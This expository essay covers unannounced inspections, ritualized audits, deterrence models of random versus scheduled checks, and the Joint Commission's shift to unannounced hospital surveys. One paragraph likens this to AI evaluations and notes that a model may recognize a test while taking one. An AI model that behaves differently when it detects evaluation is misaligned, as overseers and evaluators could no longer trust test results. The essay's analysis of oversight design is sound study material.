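# Unannounced inspections and other ways to keep oversight adversarial

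## How inspections turn into rituals

An inspection is a visit in which outsiders check whether an organization follows a set of rules. An audit is a check of its records or the systems that produce them, such as the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Accreditation is a certificate that an organization meets published standards, which an accrediting body grants after a visit and reconsiders every few years. The three overlap a good deal. Hospital accreditors, for example, inspect hospitals and spend much of the visit reading records, though they call the visit a "survey" and themselves "surveyors". Australia requires all its hospitals to go through accreditation. The purpose, according to Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, is to ensure that hospitals meet at least a minimum standard and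 that patients benefit.

The inspector may be a government agency, a non-profit accreditor or a private firm, and the inspected party a hospital, a factory, a bank or a nursing home. Patients, investors, insurers and ministers accountable to parliament rely on the results. They need an inspector because they rarely see inside the place themselves, which also makes it hard for them to notice when an inspection has been worthless. The inspected party often pays for the inspection. When Australia handed nursing-home inspection to an accreditation agency in the late 1990s, fees from the homes were to supply most of the agency's budget, at about US$7,000 for a 60-bed home (Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite 2007, *Regulating Aged Care*).

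### Rituals of verification

The idea that such checks can become rituals owes most to Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics. From the early 1980s, Britain and North America introduced medical, environmental, teaching and many other audits. Power (1999), in *The Audit Society* (first published in 1997), traced this growth to political demands for accountability and control. He argued that many of these checks had become "shallow rituals of verification" that reassured the people who relied on them and crowded out better ways of learning how an organization was doing. But in a mid-1990s piece for The Independent, he accepted that organizations need demanding audits, because without outside oversight both business and the public sector drift towards fraud and waste. Power (2000), in *The audit society*, conceded that many of the book's claims still needed empirical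 support, and that researchers had yet to show that the growth of auditing extended beyond Britain.

A good part of the evidence that inspections turn into rituals comes from nursing homes. John Braithwaite and his co-authors watched inspections in the United States, England and Australia from the 1980s into the 2000s. They use the sociologist Robert Merton's definition of ritualism, which is accepting the official means of reaching a goal while losing sight of the goal. In one large American city, they went with inspectors to a home with rodent droppings on the floor. A paramedic had complained that two nurses there stood waiting for the ambulance while a patient's heart stopped. After an earlier inspection, the home had been required to write goals into its residents' care plans, and it had done so. One goal was to smoke in the room only three days a week. Another was for a resident to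 control his "upset and demanding behavior" twice a day.

Ritualization happens when an inspection or audit gradually becomes a routine that an organization can pass without changing or revealing how it normally works.

Inspections can turn into rituals without anyone intending it. Braithwaite and colleagues describe a chain that starts after a scandal, when a politician wants something to show the public. The head of the agency wants a report that will reassure the politician, so inspectors want documents that prove the nursing home meets the standards. The administrator then presses the nurses, who press the care assistants, who fill in the forms. At each step, a new rule is the easiest thing to offer. New rules seldom come with extra inspectors, so inspectors check the older rules a little less carefully. By the late 1980s, American inspectors had about a thousand federal and state rules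 to check, and they coped by forgetting many of them. Critics had pressed Power for a mechanism like this to explain why the effects of auditing persist, and in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, Power (2024) looks for one in the making of audit trails.

Inspectors can become as ritualistic as the people they inspect. In 1985 New York State evaluated a new inspection system in which nurses followed set protocols. One inspector went to watch staff treat a pressure sore and concluded that the care was poor and the sore was getting worse. The evaluators counted this as a source of unreliability, because the protocol called only for a review of the patient's chart.

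Ritualization is easy to confuse with fraud, and the line between them is sometimes thin. An aide who charts care she never gave has committed fraud. The home with the smoking goal had not lied, because it did have written goals and its residents could meet them. Braithwaite and colleagues distinguish managers who capitulate from managers who play games. Those who capitulate do what the inspector asks but stop once she has gone, which produces "roller-coaster" compliance. Those who play games study the rules for ways around them. Some American homes in effect had a nurse who specialized in this, coding residents' conditions to the home's advantage while mostly staying within the law.

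Ritual is distinct from capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. Australian nursing-home regulation was partly captured in the early 1990s, when two rival industry associations competed to resist the inspectors and one of them kept dossiers on individuals. The government gave up its plan to raise the standards over time and took pride in the growing share of homes that met them. Capture and ritual reinforced each other there, but an inspection can become a ritual even when the inspector hasn't been captured, if she is allowed to look only at the chart. Makkai and Braithwaite compared 173 Australian inspectors across 410 homes and found that those who had worked in the industry were no more lenient than the rest, which gives little support to the usual suspicion of such inspectors.

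### One hospital, month by month

Most accounts of ritual are anecdotes, but Devkaran and O'Farrell (2015) measured it at a private 150-bed hospital in Abu Dhabi in *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures*. Joint Commission International, the overseas affiliate of the American accreditor The Joint Commission, surveyed the hospital every three years on a schedule the hospital knew. The visit fell in December 2009. Devkaran and O'Farrell tracked 27 measures from January 2009 to December 2012, using a random 24 percent of each month's patient records, 12,000 in all. Most of the measures recorded whether staff had done and documented something, such as a pain assessment, a consent form for anesthesia, or the "time-out" in which a surgical team stops to confirm the patient and the procedure. Only seven were outcomes, such as infections and deaths.

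The method, an interrupted time series, fits a line to each measure and allows it to break at the visit:

measure = β₀ + β₁ × (month) + β₂ × (0 before the visit, 1 after) + β₃ × (months since the visit) + error

Here β₁ is the monthly trend during the run-up, β₂ is the jump or drop at the visit, and β₃ is the change in trend afterwards, so the trend after the visit is β₁ + β₃.

Before the visit, 20 of the 27 measures had an upward trend, and the trend was statistically significant for 13 of them. At the visit, seven measures became significantly worse and two became better. After the visit, 13 measures had a significantly worse trend than before, and one had a better trend. The visit had no significant effect on 11 measures.

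These counts make the aftermath sound worse than it was. Completion of anesthesia consent forms started at about 55 percent and rose by 5 points a month before the visit. Afterward the trend was 4.95 points a month lower, so completion leveled off rather than declined. The estimated 15-point drop at the visit is also misleading, because the fitted line had reached an impossible 115 percent or so by December, and the drop only brings it back to 100. Six of the seven significant drops, including this one, start from a fitted line that was already above 100 percent. When Devkaran and O'Farrell averaged 17 of the measures, they found a dip straight after the surveyors left, but performance then stayed around 90 percent for three years, about 20 points above its level at the start of 2009.

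The steep climb remains, and it came when it did because hospitals had to show the surveyors a four-month record of compliance. Devkaran and O'Farrell blame the stall on staff having no reason to keep improving when the next visit was three years away, but a measure that has reached its ceiling will stall whatever the staff do. There was no comparison hospital, and the hospital had other projects under way, including a surgical-safety protocol it introduced in July 2009. The death rate did not change significantly. The records also don't show whether staff had begun to explain the risks of anesthesia to patients or just to get the form signed.

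That last uncertainty matters because preparing for an inspection is not in itself a fault. A hospital that reads the standards, finds that it falls short and fixes the problem has done what the accreditor hoped. Due, Thorsen and Kousgaard (2021), in *The survey visit as a key evaluative event in accreditation*, found a good deal of this honest preparation among Danish family doctors, whose clinics went through mandatory accreditation between 2016 and 2018. The clinics had a year's notice. The accreditor told its surveyors to start from trust: "We believe in what we are told, unless there is reason not to." It ended up accrediting 1,596 of 1,606 clinics. Due and colleagues interviewed doctors and staff at 11 clinics before and after the visit, observed nearly all of the visits, and concluded that most of these people had tried to meet the standards and to show their clinics as they were.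 The few who misrepresented things did so over standards that they thought excessive. Due and colleagues also concluded that surveyors would find this kind of misrepresentation hard to detect. Trust worked, in other words, about as far as the doctors agreed with the rules. (A doctor who had misled the surveyors might also not have told an interviewer, so the true number could be higher.)

### Adversarial oversight

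Where that agreement is in doubt, an inspector can make the check adversarial by assuming that the inspected party may be performing and designing the check so that performing does not help. Her manner can still be friendly, and there is some evidence that it should be. Makkai and Braithwaite followed Australian nursing homes over two years and sorted the inspectors by style. Compliance improved by 39 percent in homes whose inspectors confronted failures firmly but treated the staff with respect. It fell by about as much in homes whose inspectors treated the staff as bad people, and by less in homes with tolerant, understanding inspectors. These were not randomized comparisons, and the inspectors may have adapted their style to the home, but the gap is large.

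An organization can prepare a performance for inspectors because it usually knows four things in advance: when the inspectors will come, who they are, what they will check, and how little they stand to lose by being lenient. Oversight can be designed to counter each of these.

Staff who know the date of an inspection can make the place look better than usual. Braithwaite and colleagues saw extra staff, flowers, pets and entertainers arrive at nursing homes before announced inspections, and before American inspections when someone had tipped off the home. When they mistakenly arrived half an hour early at a Sydney home in 2005, they found staff spraying the entire home with scent to dull the smell of urine. Scanlan and colleagues list another tactic, in which hospitals roster their most compliant staff for the inspection. The remedy is to give less warning. A short-notice inspection gives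 the organization perhaps 48 hours' notice, and an unannounced one gives none before the inspectors arrive. The Joint Commission made its hospital surveys unannounced in 2006. Small amounts of notice can matter too. Australian law required notice even for "spot checks" of nursing homes, so inspectors mostly telephoned from the car park.

Staff who know which visitor is the inspector can distract her, steer her around the building or befriend her, all tactics that Scanlan and colleagues list. In a covert test, the inspector avoids this by posing as an ordinary customer, patient or user and recording how staff treat her. The commercial version is called mystery shopping.

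The most useful thing for a home to know in advance may be what the inspectors will check. When American inspectors began to count how many residents took part in activities, homes could wheel in sleeping residents to raise the number. Braithwaite and colleagues sum up the administrators' attitude as "Give us the rules and we'll play the game." Inspectorates can respond by changing the questions, keeping them secret, letting inspectors choose what to look at only after they arrive, or sending a different inspector who will look at different things. But this makes results harder to compare from one home or one year to the next, and managers of badly rated homes complain that the system is arbitrary. The United States adopted so many detailed rules in the first place partly because of complaints like these.

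Inspections can also become rituals because inspectors in most systems risk little by being lenient. The inspectors at the home with the rodent droppings thought it should probably close. But a nursing-home lawyer had recently grilled them over another case, and they responded weakly because they did not want to repeat the experience. In Australia, supervisors sometimes changed findings of non-compliance without telling the inspectors why, and tougher inspectors were more likely to quit. All these people had more to lose by being strict than by wrongly reporting compliance. Oversight can be designed to give auditors a stake in being right. A second, independent measurement, called a back-check, can expose a careless or false report. Somebody other than the inspected party can choose and pay the auditor. The law can also make auditors liable to the people who relied on a faulty audit.

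In artificial intelligence, all four questions arise for both the developer and the model. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, is a computer program that acquires its abilities through training on very large amounts of data, instead of having them written in line by line. The developer is the company that trains it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model evaluation is a test of what the model can do or how it behaves, for example whether it will help with a dangerous request. Developers run many evaluations themselves. An outside evaluator, perhaps a government institute or a non-profit, runs its own tests or checks the developer's. The developer can prepare for an inspection much as a hospital does, and the model may be able to recognize a test while taking one.

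## When surprise changes behavior and when it does not

An organization that does not know when inspectors will come cannot prepare specially for their visit, but it may not behave any better the rest of the time. Economists study whether it does with a simple model of deterrence, in which an organization weighs the cost of following a rule against the risk of being caught breaking it.

### A hundred days

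Suppose that following a rule costs an organization c each day, in staff time or lost output. If an inspector comes on a day when the organization is breaking the rule, it pays a penalty F. If the chance of an inspection that day is p, the organization does better by complying when

p × F > c

The left side is the expected penalty for that day. F can be a fine, a closure, a lost accreditation or bad press. Strictly, p is the organization's own estimate of the chance that an inspector comes and notices the problem.

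Suppose compliance costs 1 per day over a period of 100 days, and the inspector can make about one visit. If she announces the date, the probability of inspection, p, is 1 on that day and 0 on the other 99. Any penalty above 1 will make the organization comply on the day of the visit, but no penalty will make it comply on any other day.

Now suppose she gives no notice, and each day has an independent 1-in-100 chance of a visit. With a penalty of 50, the expected penalty is 0.5 a day, which is less than the cost of complying, so the organization never complies. With a penalty of 150, the expected penalty is 1.5 a day, and it complies on all 100 days. The organization switches at a penalty of 100, and below that, surprise produces fewer compliant days than an announcement would.

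This all-or-nothing result comes partly from assuming that every organization has the same cost. If costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 2, then with a penalty of 50 and a 1-in-100 daily chance of inspection, the quarter of organizations with costs below 0.5 will comply every day. The average is then 25 compliant days per organization, compared with one for the announced visit. Surprise therefore does worse than an announcement only when the expected penalty is so small that almost no organization complies because of it.

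Even when unannounced visits don't change how an organization behaves, they can make inspections more accurate, because the inspector sees the place as it normally is. An announced visit shows her one good day and leads to a misleading report.

Past failures also often leave traces, contrary to what the example assumes. The hospital in Abu Dhabi had to show its surveyors a four-month record of compliance, so even an announced visit covered those four months, at least for whatever staff wrote down. An announced visit can also reveal problems that are slow to fix, since a hospital can't train its nurses overnight the way it can put out flowers.

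### When to announce

With a penalty of 50, the inspector has a better option than either of the two above. She can tell the organization that she will come only during the first 40 days, with a 1-in-40 chance on each day. The expected penalty on each of those days is 1.25, so the organization complies for all 40, and she still makes one visit on average.

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, analyzed when this kind of concentration is worthwhile, using the example of police trying to deter speeding. If there are too few police to deter speeding everywhere, secret patrols spread over the whole road deter nobody, and the police do better to announce which stretches they are watching. If there are enough police, or the fines are high enough, they should keep the locations secret and slow traffic everywhere. Lazear's main subject was school testing. Students who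 find learning hard may study nothing if they could be tested on anything, so for them the school should announce exactly what the test requires, even if this leads to teaching to the test. More able students learn more when the requirements are vaguer.

Police departments concentrate enforcement in time as well as in space. In *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010) showed that intermittent bursts of heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for several police objectives, and found support for the theory in Belgian police traffic data. If police can't keep the risk above the threshold every day, a crackdown that looks arbitrary may be a way to do so on some days.

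### Mixing random and scheduled inspections

In the 100-day example, what the organization does today matters only today. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, studied firms whose quality lasts. In their model a firm is either good or bad, and its effort changes the odds of moving from one state to the other. Outsiders cannot see which state it is in until an inspector visits and publishes the result. The firm earns more when the public thinks it is good, so reputation, rather than fines, gives it a reason to make an effort.

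Effort today pays off only if the good quality survives until the next inspection, so a distant inspection motivates less than a near one. The firm keeps working as long as, at every moment,

E[e^(−(r + λ)T)] ≥ q

where T is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ is the speed at which quality changes, and q is a threshold that rises with the cost of effort. E means the average over the possible inspection dates.

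Suppose that r + λ is 1 per year and q is one half. With a fixed schedule, the inspector must come at least every 8.3 months. The firm's motive is weakest just after a visit, when the next is furthest away, and visits must be frequent enough to make it sufficient even then. For the rest of the cycle the motive is stronger than it needs to be. If the inspector is equally likely to come on any day, the motive stays constant, and one visit a year on average is enough. Random timing saves about 30 percent of the inspections.

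Random timing can also send an inspector back to a site she visited last month, when she already knows roughly what she would find. This is a drawback if she wants the information for its own sake, for example to steer parents towards better schools or to find a hazard before it causes an accident. In that case, she does better to wait until her knowledge is stale and visit on a fixed date.

When the regulator wants both incentives and information, Varas and colleagues found that the best policy is a mixture. After an inspection, each firm gets a "holiday" during which nobody visits. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects a fraction of the firms immediately. She inspects the others at random, with a probability that stays constant however long they have waited. With the numbers above and a six-month holiday, she would have to inspect about 65 percent of firms as the holiday ended and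 the rest at an average rate of once a year.

They also found that scheduled reviews work better when inspections are cheap and random ones when inspections are expensive. Lazear recommended announcing when monitoring is expensive, but he made different assumptions. His police may be unable to deter everyone, so they have to choose where to deter. The regulator in the later model always inspects enough to keep every firm putting in effort, and looks for the cheapest way to do it. An inspectorate with few visits and weak penalties is in Lazear's position, and would be wrong to adopt random visits just because they are efficient for a regulator with many visits and strong penalties.

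### Inspection windows

Few inspectorates use a truly constant risk. More often they set an inspection window, the span of time within which an unannounced visit must fall. Suppose that a visit is equally likely in each of months 19 to 36 after the last one. The risk is then zero for the first 18 months. In any later month m, for an organization still waiting, it is

1 / (37 − m)

If a visit must happen by month 36 and is equally likely in each remaining month, a site that has not yet been visited has a 1 in 18 chance of a visit in month 19, 1 in 9 in month 28 and 1 in 2 in month 35. In month 36 the visit is certain, so it is effectively announced.

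If complying costs 1 a month, a penalty of 6 makes the organization start complying in month 32, and a penalty of 20 makes it start in month 19. No penalty changes its behavior in the first 18 months, unless compliance takes so long to rebuild that it has to start early. An inspection window therefore works much better for things like staff training than for things like hand-washing.

An alternative is to set the chance of inspection at 1 in 27.5 every month, which gives the same average gap between visits. Any penalty above 27.5 would then deter violations in every month. But about a quarter of organizations would go more than three years without an inspection, which a regulator would struggle to defend after an accident at one of them. The Joint Commission has used a window much like the one in the example.

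### Air monitors on a published schedule

The model implies that people who know the inspection date will behave better on that date, and only if the penalty matters to them. This is usually hard to test because nobody measures what happens when inspectors are away. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, found a case where such measurements existed. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses a network of ground monitors to judge whether counties meet the legal limits on particulate matter, the fine particles in smoke and exhaust. Many of these monitors run only one day in six, because technicians have to collect filters and analyze them in a laboratory. A site cost about $21,000 a year to run on that schedule and $41,000 to run daily. The agency publishes the calendar a year ahead.

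Zou used a NASA satellite that passes over at about 10:30 every morning and estimates the particles in the air from how much sunlight they block. The study compared the air in the 10-kilometer square around each of 1,193 monitoring sites, in 563 counties, on monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013. Weather and traffic should not follow a six-day cycle, so a difference would suggest that the six-day monitoring schedule was the cause.

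Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days. It was flat across the five unmonitored days and dropped on the sixth, when monitoring took place. The gap is about as large as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around some 800 monitors of other hazardous pollutants, most of which are measured on the same schedule but have no legal limit. Zou also looked at 490 sites that shut down. The gap at those sites had been about 2.1 percent, and it closed after monitoring ended because the air got worse on what would have been monitored days. That suggests people had been reducing pollution on those days, not just moving it to the next day.

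The gap varied with a county's recent pollution, and this variation is the result that best fits the model. The gap was more than 7 percent when a county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and there was no gap when they had been far below it. Breaking the limits brings stricter permits for factories and can cost a state federal highway money, so there is reason to cut pollution on monitored days in a county near the limit but not in a clean one.

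No single factory can do much about a county's reading, and factories rarely see last month's figures, so Zou looked at local governments. Many issue public warnings on high-pollution days, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou examined 6,232 of these warnings and found they were 10 percent more likely to begin on a monitored day. That is only about 100 extra warnings, too few to explain the whole gap, but it is direct evidence that officials knew the monitoring calendar and used it. Counties with many wood-product plants, which typically run at about 60 percent of capacity and can cut back for a day, were also more likely to have large gaps.

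At sites that measured one day in three, the gap was below 0.3 percent and not statistically significant, although Zou still found signs of gaming at some of them. Zou considered a random schedule, but crews need to know when to put out the filters, and it is unclear whether a calendar that local agencies had in advance would stay hidden from local polluters. Measuring more often or continuously avoids this problem but does not help if the monitor is off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 American monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors whose shutdowns looked strategic.

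### Restaurants and fish markets

The air-quality study shows what people do when they know the date, but not what happens when an organization used to surprise visits starts getting notice. That change is closer to the choice an inspectorate faces. Health inspectors in Maricopa County, Arizona, normally arrive at kitchens unannounced. During the pandemic, from May 2020, they inspected kitchens in places like hospitals and nursing homes by video call at an agreed time, while most restaurants still got surprise visits. *Anticipated Monitoring, Inhibited Detection, and Diminished Deterrence* (Makofske, 2024) compared 619 kitchens that switched with 13,660 that did not.

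An inspector sees less through a camera, so Makofske first looked at five violations that are found by a test, such as food stored at the wrong temperature. Staff run these tests on camera, and a violation will show up unless somebody has fixed it beforehand. Inspectors found 53 percent fewer of these violations on video, and the drop disappeared as soon as surprise visits returned. Most of the drop appeared at the first video inspection, so the kitchens did not need time to learn to fix violations beforehand.

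Violations of all kinds fell by 39 percent during video inspections. At the first surprise visit afterwards, they were 25 percent above their earlier average, which suggests that kitchens had let standards slip once they knew they would get warning. The comparison can't fully rule out that the pandemic strained nursing homes and hospitals more than other kitchens. Still, the result matches an earlier finding from Las Vegas, where inspectors often visit several restaurants in the same casino or mall in one trip. Makofske (2021), in *Spoiled food and spoiled surprises*, found that the same restaurant did worse when the inspector visited it first than when it had warning that she was coming. The difference came from violations that staff can fix quickly.

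Chile bans the sale of hake, a popular fish, every September while it breeds. In 2015 the national fish service let researchers randomize which groups of market vendors its inspectors visited, how often, and whether on a regular schedule or on changing days. Vendors caught selling hake were fined $200, about two weeks' earnings, and lost the fish. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak 2022) tracked illegal sales by sending in people who posed as shoppers. Inspections reduced sales but did not end them. Those on a regular schedule became less effective over the month, as vendors moved their sales to other days and markets.

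More frequent visits worked less well than fewer, contrary to what p × F > c would suggest, because vendors learned from each visit how the inspectors searched. Many hid the hake and kept selling it, so although visits were more likely, each was less likely to end in a fine. The ban lasted only a month, and in simulations of Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model, frequent visits work better in the long run. But an inspector who searches the same way each time reveals her method on every visit, even an unannounced one.

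### What the model leaves out

The formula assumes that people comply only under threat. Many people would do the job properly anyway, as most of the Danish family doctors seem to have done. Subtracting professional pride from c accounts for this, and the timing of inspections then makes no difference to the behavior of someone with enough pride. Varas and colleagues extended their model in this way and found that the case for scheduled reviews gets stronger as firms care more about quality for its own sake.

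A small fine can matter if the violation also hurts a business's reputation. Maricopa County posts its inspection reports online, and the review site Yelp shows the results next to customers' comments. But the effect depends on inspectors being willing to publish bad results. A certificate that nearly everyone gets, like the Danish one, can do little to help or harm anyone's reputation.

Good inspectors also teach, by explaining why a rule exists and passing on what they have seen work elsewhere. Varas and colleagues mention that a regulator may want to study the best schools to copy them, and say that their model does not capture this. Teaching is easier when the visit is scheduled, because the right people can be there and have time to talk.

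The last thing these models leave out is the harm suspicion can do. A nurse who takes a surprise visit as an accusation may do what the inspector can check, stop caring about the rest, and stop volunteering problems. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle 2021) models a regulator who wants organizations to report their own violations as well as avoid them. In that model, predictable, periodic inspections achieve the most compliance, and the regulator suspends them while an organization is dealing with a violation it has reported. That result comes from incentives, not hurt feelings. The best evidence on how staff respond to inspectors' treatment of them is the Australian nursing-home research, where homes did better under inspectors who were firm but respectful. Those inspectors differed in manner and not in how much notice they gave, so an inspectorate may be able to arrive without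 warning and still keep the staff's trust.

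## The Joint Commission's unannounced hospital surveys

In January 2006 the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of American hospitals, stopped announcing its regular surveys. Until then, hospitals had planned their preparations around the survey date. The Commission's experience shows how an inspectorate moves to unannounced visits, and how much warning hospitals can still get under a system that officially gives none.

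### Medicare and deemed status

The Joint Commission is a private non-profit organization that began work in 1951. It accredits more than 80 percent of American hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission to cut more than 700 hospital standards in accreditation overhaul*. In all, it accredits or certifies more than 23,000 healthcare organizations and programs.

Hospitals want the Joint Commission's approval mainly because of Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people. To receive Medicare payments, a hospital must meet federal health and safety rules called the conditions of participation. A state agency can inspect the hospital on the federal government's behalf, or a private accreditor can survey it against standards at least as strict as Medicare's. If the hospital passes the accreditor's survey, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS),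 the federal agency that runs Medicare, "deems" it to have met the federal rules, which is known as deemed status. CMS (2025) described both routes when it renewed the Joint Commission's authority until July 2030.

Accreditation is therefore voluntary, and a hospital that dislikes the Joint Commission can use another accreditor or the state. But few general hospitals could manage without Medicare's money, so nearly all have to satisfy one of them. Failing to do so can mean losing that money, so the penalty F in the deterrence model can be very large.

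### From announced to unannounced

For decades the Joint Commission surveyed each hospital every three years, on a date the hospital knew weeks or months ahead. From 1993 it also conducted one-day surveys each year at a random 5 percent of the organizations it accredited. At that rate, a hospital could expect one about every 20 years.

The Joint Commission called these random surveys unannounced, but it gave hospitals at least 24 hours' notice. They also came at about the 18-month mark, halfway between regular surveys, and concentrated on standards that hospitals in general had struggled with the year before. "So you knew when to worry about it," Paul Schyve, a senior vice president, admitted in *JCAHO's one concession*, a trade report from 1999. (JCAHO was the organization's acronym at the time.)

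Schyve was speaking just after the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services had published four critical reports on hospital oversight, based on a two-year study that Relias Media's *Ding-dong! JCAHO calling* (1999) summarized. The Inspector General found that Joint Commission surveys helped to reduce risk but were unlikely to catch patterns of poor care or practitioners with doubtful skills. Surveyors moved quickly through a tightly structured visit meant largely to educate, and had little time to probe. About half of the unaccredited hospitals, which state agencies were responsible for surveying, had gone more than three years without a survey as of 1997, and some had gone eight. The Inspector General recommended more unannounced surveys and more random selection of patient records.

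Within weeks, the Joint Commission announced that from January 2000 it would give no notice of random surveys. They could now take place from nine to 30 months after a hospital's regular survey, and surveyors would look at the hospital's own past failures and complaints as well as some fixed topics. Schyve said work on the change had begun before the reports. The American Hospital Association, which had been discussing four or 16 hours' notice with the Joint Commission, complained about being left out of the decision. Sidney Wolfe, of the consumer group Public Citizen, was unimpressed: "all that's happened is they've stopped lying." He pointed out that the other 95 percent of surveys would still come on a known date.

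In March 2003, the Joint Commission's board voted to make every regular survey unannounced from January 2006. Its president, Dennis O'Leary, said that organizations were expected under the new accreditation process to meet all of the standards all of the time, and that their leaders had themselves suggested unannounced surveys as the next step (HME News, 2003). The Joint Commission first carried out 86 pilot surveys of volunteers in 2005. The participating hospitals and other organizations were mostly happy with them, according to *Watch for these changes during 2006 surveys* (2006), but approval from volunteers is weak evidence of how other organizations would respond. Their main complaint was that they needed a few minutes to collect themselves, and the Joint Commission responded by adding a planning session at the start of the visit.

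Hospitals must keep a written plan for correcting fire-safety problems in their buildings, with a deadline for each one. Darlene Christiansen, who ran accreditation operations, said that organizations used to update these plans when they knew surveyors were coming. The first unannounced surveys found deadlines that had passed with the work not done. Citations for buildings and equipment also rose overall, though Christiansen gave no figures.

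The Joint Commission planned to end its random surveys, by then redundant, in December 2007. It has kept hospital surveys unannounced since 2006, except for a period during the pandemic when it contacted organizations before sending a team. It ended that practice in March 2021, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission returns to unannounced onsite surveys March 15* (2021).

### A survey day

For years, the Joint Commission posted the surveyors' names, photographs and agenda on the hospital's private web page on the morning of an unannounced survey. Under the policy in the Joint Commission's *Changes Announced for the Survey/Review Notification Policy*, it did so by 7:30 a.m. and also emailed the chief executive. *Concerns Growing About CMS Crackdown on Survey Early Alerts and Complaint Process* (Plunkett, 2023) reports that Kurt Patton, a former director of accreditation services at the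 Joint Commission, traced the practice to the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when strangers had begun to appear at hospitals, claiming to be surveyors and asking to see sensitive areas. Many compliance managers checked the page every morning once a survey was due and alerted the hospital when a notice appeared. Since the notice sometimes went up at 7 a.m., staff could have most of an hour's warning.

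The order is now reversed, according to the 2026 edition of the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Process Guide*. The whole team arrives together, no earlier than 7:45 a.m., and shows identification at reception. The surveyors record their arrival only after that, and staff then check the hospital's page for confirmation that the visit is genuine. The surveyors normally wait until the hospital has verified who they are. Every team includes a nurse and a specialist in fire and building safety.

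Staff take the surveyors to a room that serves as their base and brief them on any current safety concerns. The surveyors ask for lists of current inpatients and the day's operations, and a floor plan. This planning session and the opening conference with senior leaders that follows each last 30 to 60 minutes, according to the Joint Commission's *Hospital Accreditation Survey Activity Guide* (2025). If the hospital cannot produce its documents promptly, the surveyors go straight to the wards. Otherwise, up to two hours can pass between their arrival and their first look at a patient's care.

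Most of the rest of the survey consists of tracers. In a tracer, a surveyor picks a patient and follows that person's path through the hospital, comparing the record with what she sees and hears. For a surgical patient, she might read the consent form and the anesthesia notes, then ask the patient what staff explained before the operation. She watches treatments if the patient agrees, and asks the staff short practical questions, such as "If you smelled smoke, what would you do?" Each tracer takes one to two hours. Over the whole survey, the number of inpatients the team reviews is at least 10 percent of the hospital's daily average, with a minimum of 30 at all but the smallest general hospitals.

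Tracers are harder to rehearse than a review of old files because surveyors prefer patients who are in the hospital that day, so nobody can polish the right records a month ahead. Surveyors can also use tracers to check whether a patient who signed a consent form understands the risks, which the Abu Dhabi data did not show. But hospital staff still have some influence over the visit, because they help surveyors identify suitable patients on each ward, supply escorts and negotiate the times of many meetings.

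Each morning after the first, the surveyors also brief the hospital's leaders on what they saw the day before. This is fair to the hospital, but it lets managers fix the same fault elsewhere before the surveyors get there. Only the first day of a survey is a surprise. A survey can last five days, as Stefanacci told doctors at Kaweah Health, a Californian hospital, in *Preparing for the Joint Commission*.

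Surveyors record each unmet standard as a "requirement for improvement" and place it on a grid according to how likely it is to harm someone and how widespread it is. The grid does not affect the accreditation decision. The hospital may have to send evidence that it has corrected the problem. A failure serious enough to breach one of Medicare's conditions leads to a follow-up survey about 45 days later.

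### What a hospital still knows

A hospital can estimate when its next unannounced survey will come from the date of its last one. In 2006 the Joint Commission set the window for later surveys at 18 to 39 months after the first unannounced one, according to Relias Media's *Are you prepared for an unannounced visit from the Joint Commission?* CMS now requires a survey at least every 36 months. It wrote in *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a federal regulation, that accreditors generally return after 32 to 36 months.

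That leaves an effective window of about four months. If a visit is equally likely in each of them, the monthly risk starts at 1 in 4, so even a small penalty would make a hospital comply while the window is open. But the window is closed for almost nine-tenths of the cycle, compared with half in the earlier example. (CMS was describing accreditors in general, and the Joint Commission may spread its visits more widely.)

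Some facilities could narrow down the timing of a survey further. They told CMS that their accreditor came in the same week or month of every cycle, or that it signaled an upcoming survey by collecting a payment or confirming an address.

Hospitals could also name up to 10 "blackout" dates on which they preferred not to be surveyed, although the Joint Commission might come anyway. Patton said these were useful for religious holidays and for retreats that took leaders off site. Ten dates make little difference in a window of nearly two years, but they are more than a tenth of the roughly 85 weekdays in a four-month window. Because the people who usually keep order are away on these dates, a surveyor might learn more about everyday compliance then than on an ordinary day.

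Some organizations still get a week's notice, though hospitals do not. *The Unannounced Survey Process Fact Sheet*, from the Joint Commission, lists sleep centers, office-based surgery practices, most behavioral health services, small home-care agencies and small laboratories, among others, as long as they do not rely on the survey for deemed status. Surveyors who arrived unannounced at a practice with two doctors might find nobody there.

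Finally, hospitals know much of what the surveyors will ask, though not which patients they will choose. Nancy Kupka, a project director at the Joint Commission, said in 2006, "There's really no script that organizations can study for." But the Joint Commission's 629-page process guide contains the forms surveyors use, the documents they request and a separate tool for inspecting the kitchen. Its newsletter ranks the top findings from the previous year's hospital surveys. Since January 2026 the general public has been able to read the standards online too, as Katten's *The Joint Commission's 2025 Accreditation Overhaul* (2025) noted.

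### Constant readiness

When the Joint Commission stopped announcing survey dates, hospitals tried to be ready all the time. At the Texas hospital where Sue Sebazco ran infection control and employee health, a team walked through the wards asking staff where to report an injury or what to do after a needlestick. Those who answered correctly got candy and a raffle ticket for prizes such as a free cafeteria meal. The University of California's medical center at Irvine set up a committee that met twice a month to compare the center's performance with the standards. Volunteers and staff on light duties also checked whether colleagues cleaned their hands, making at least 20 observations a month on each unit.

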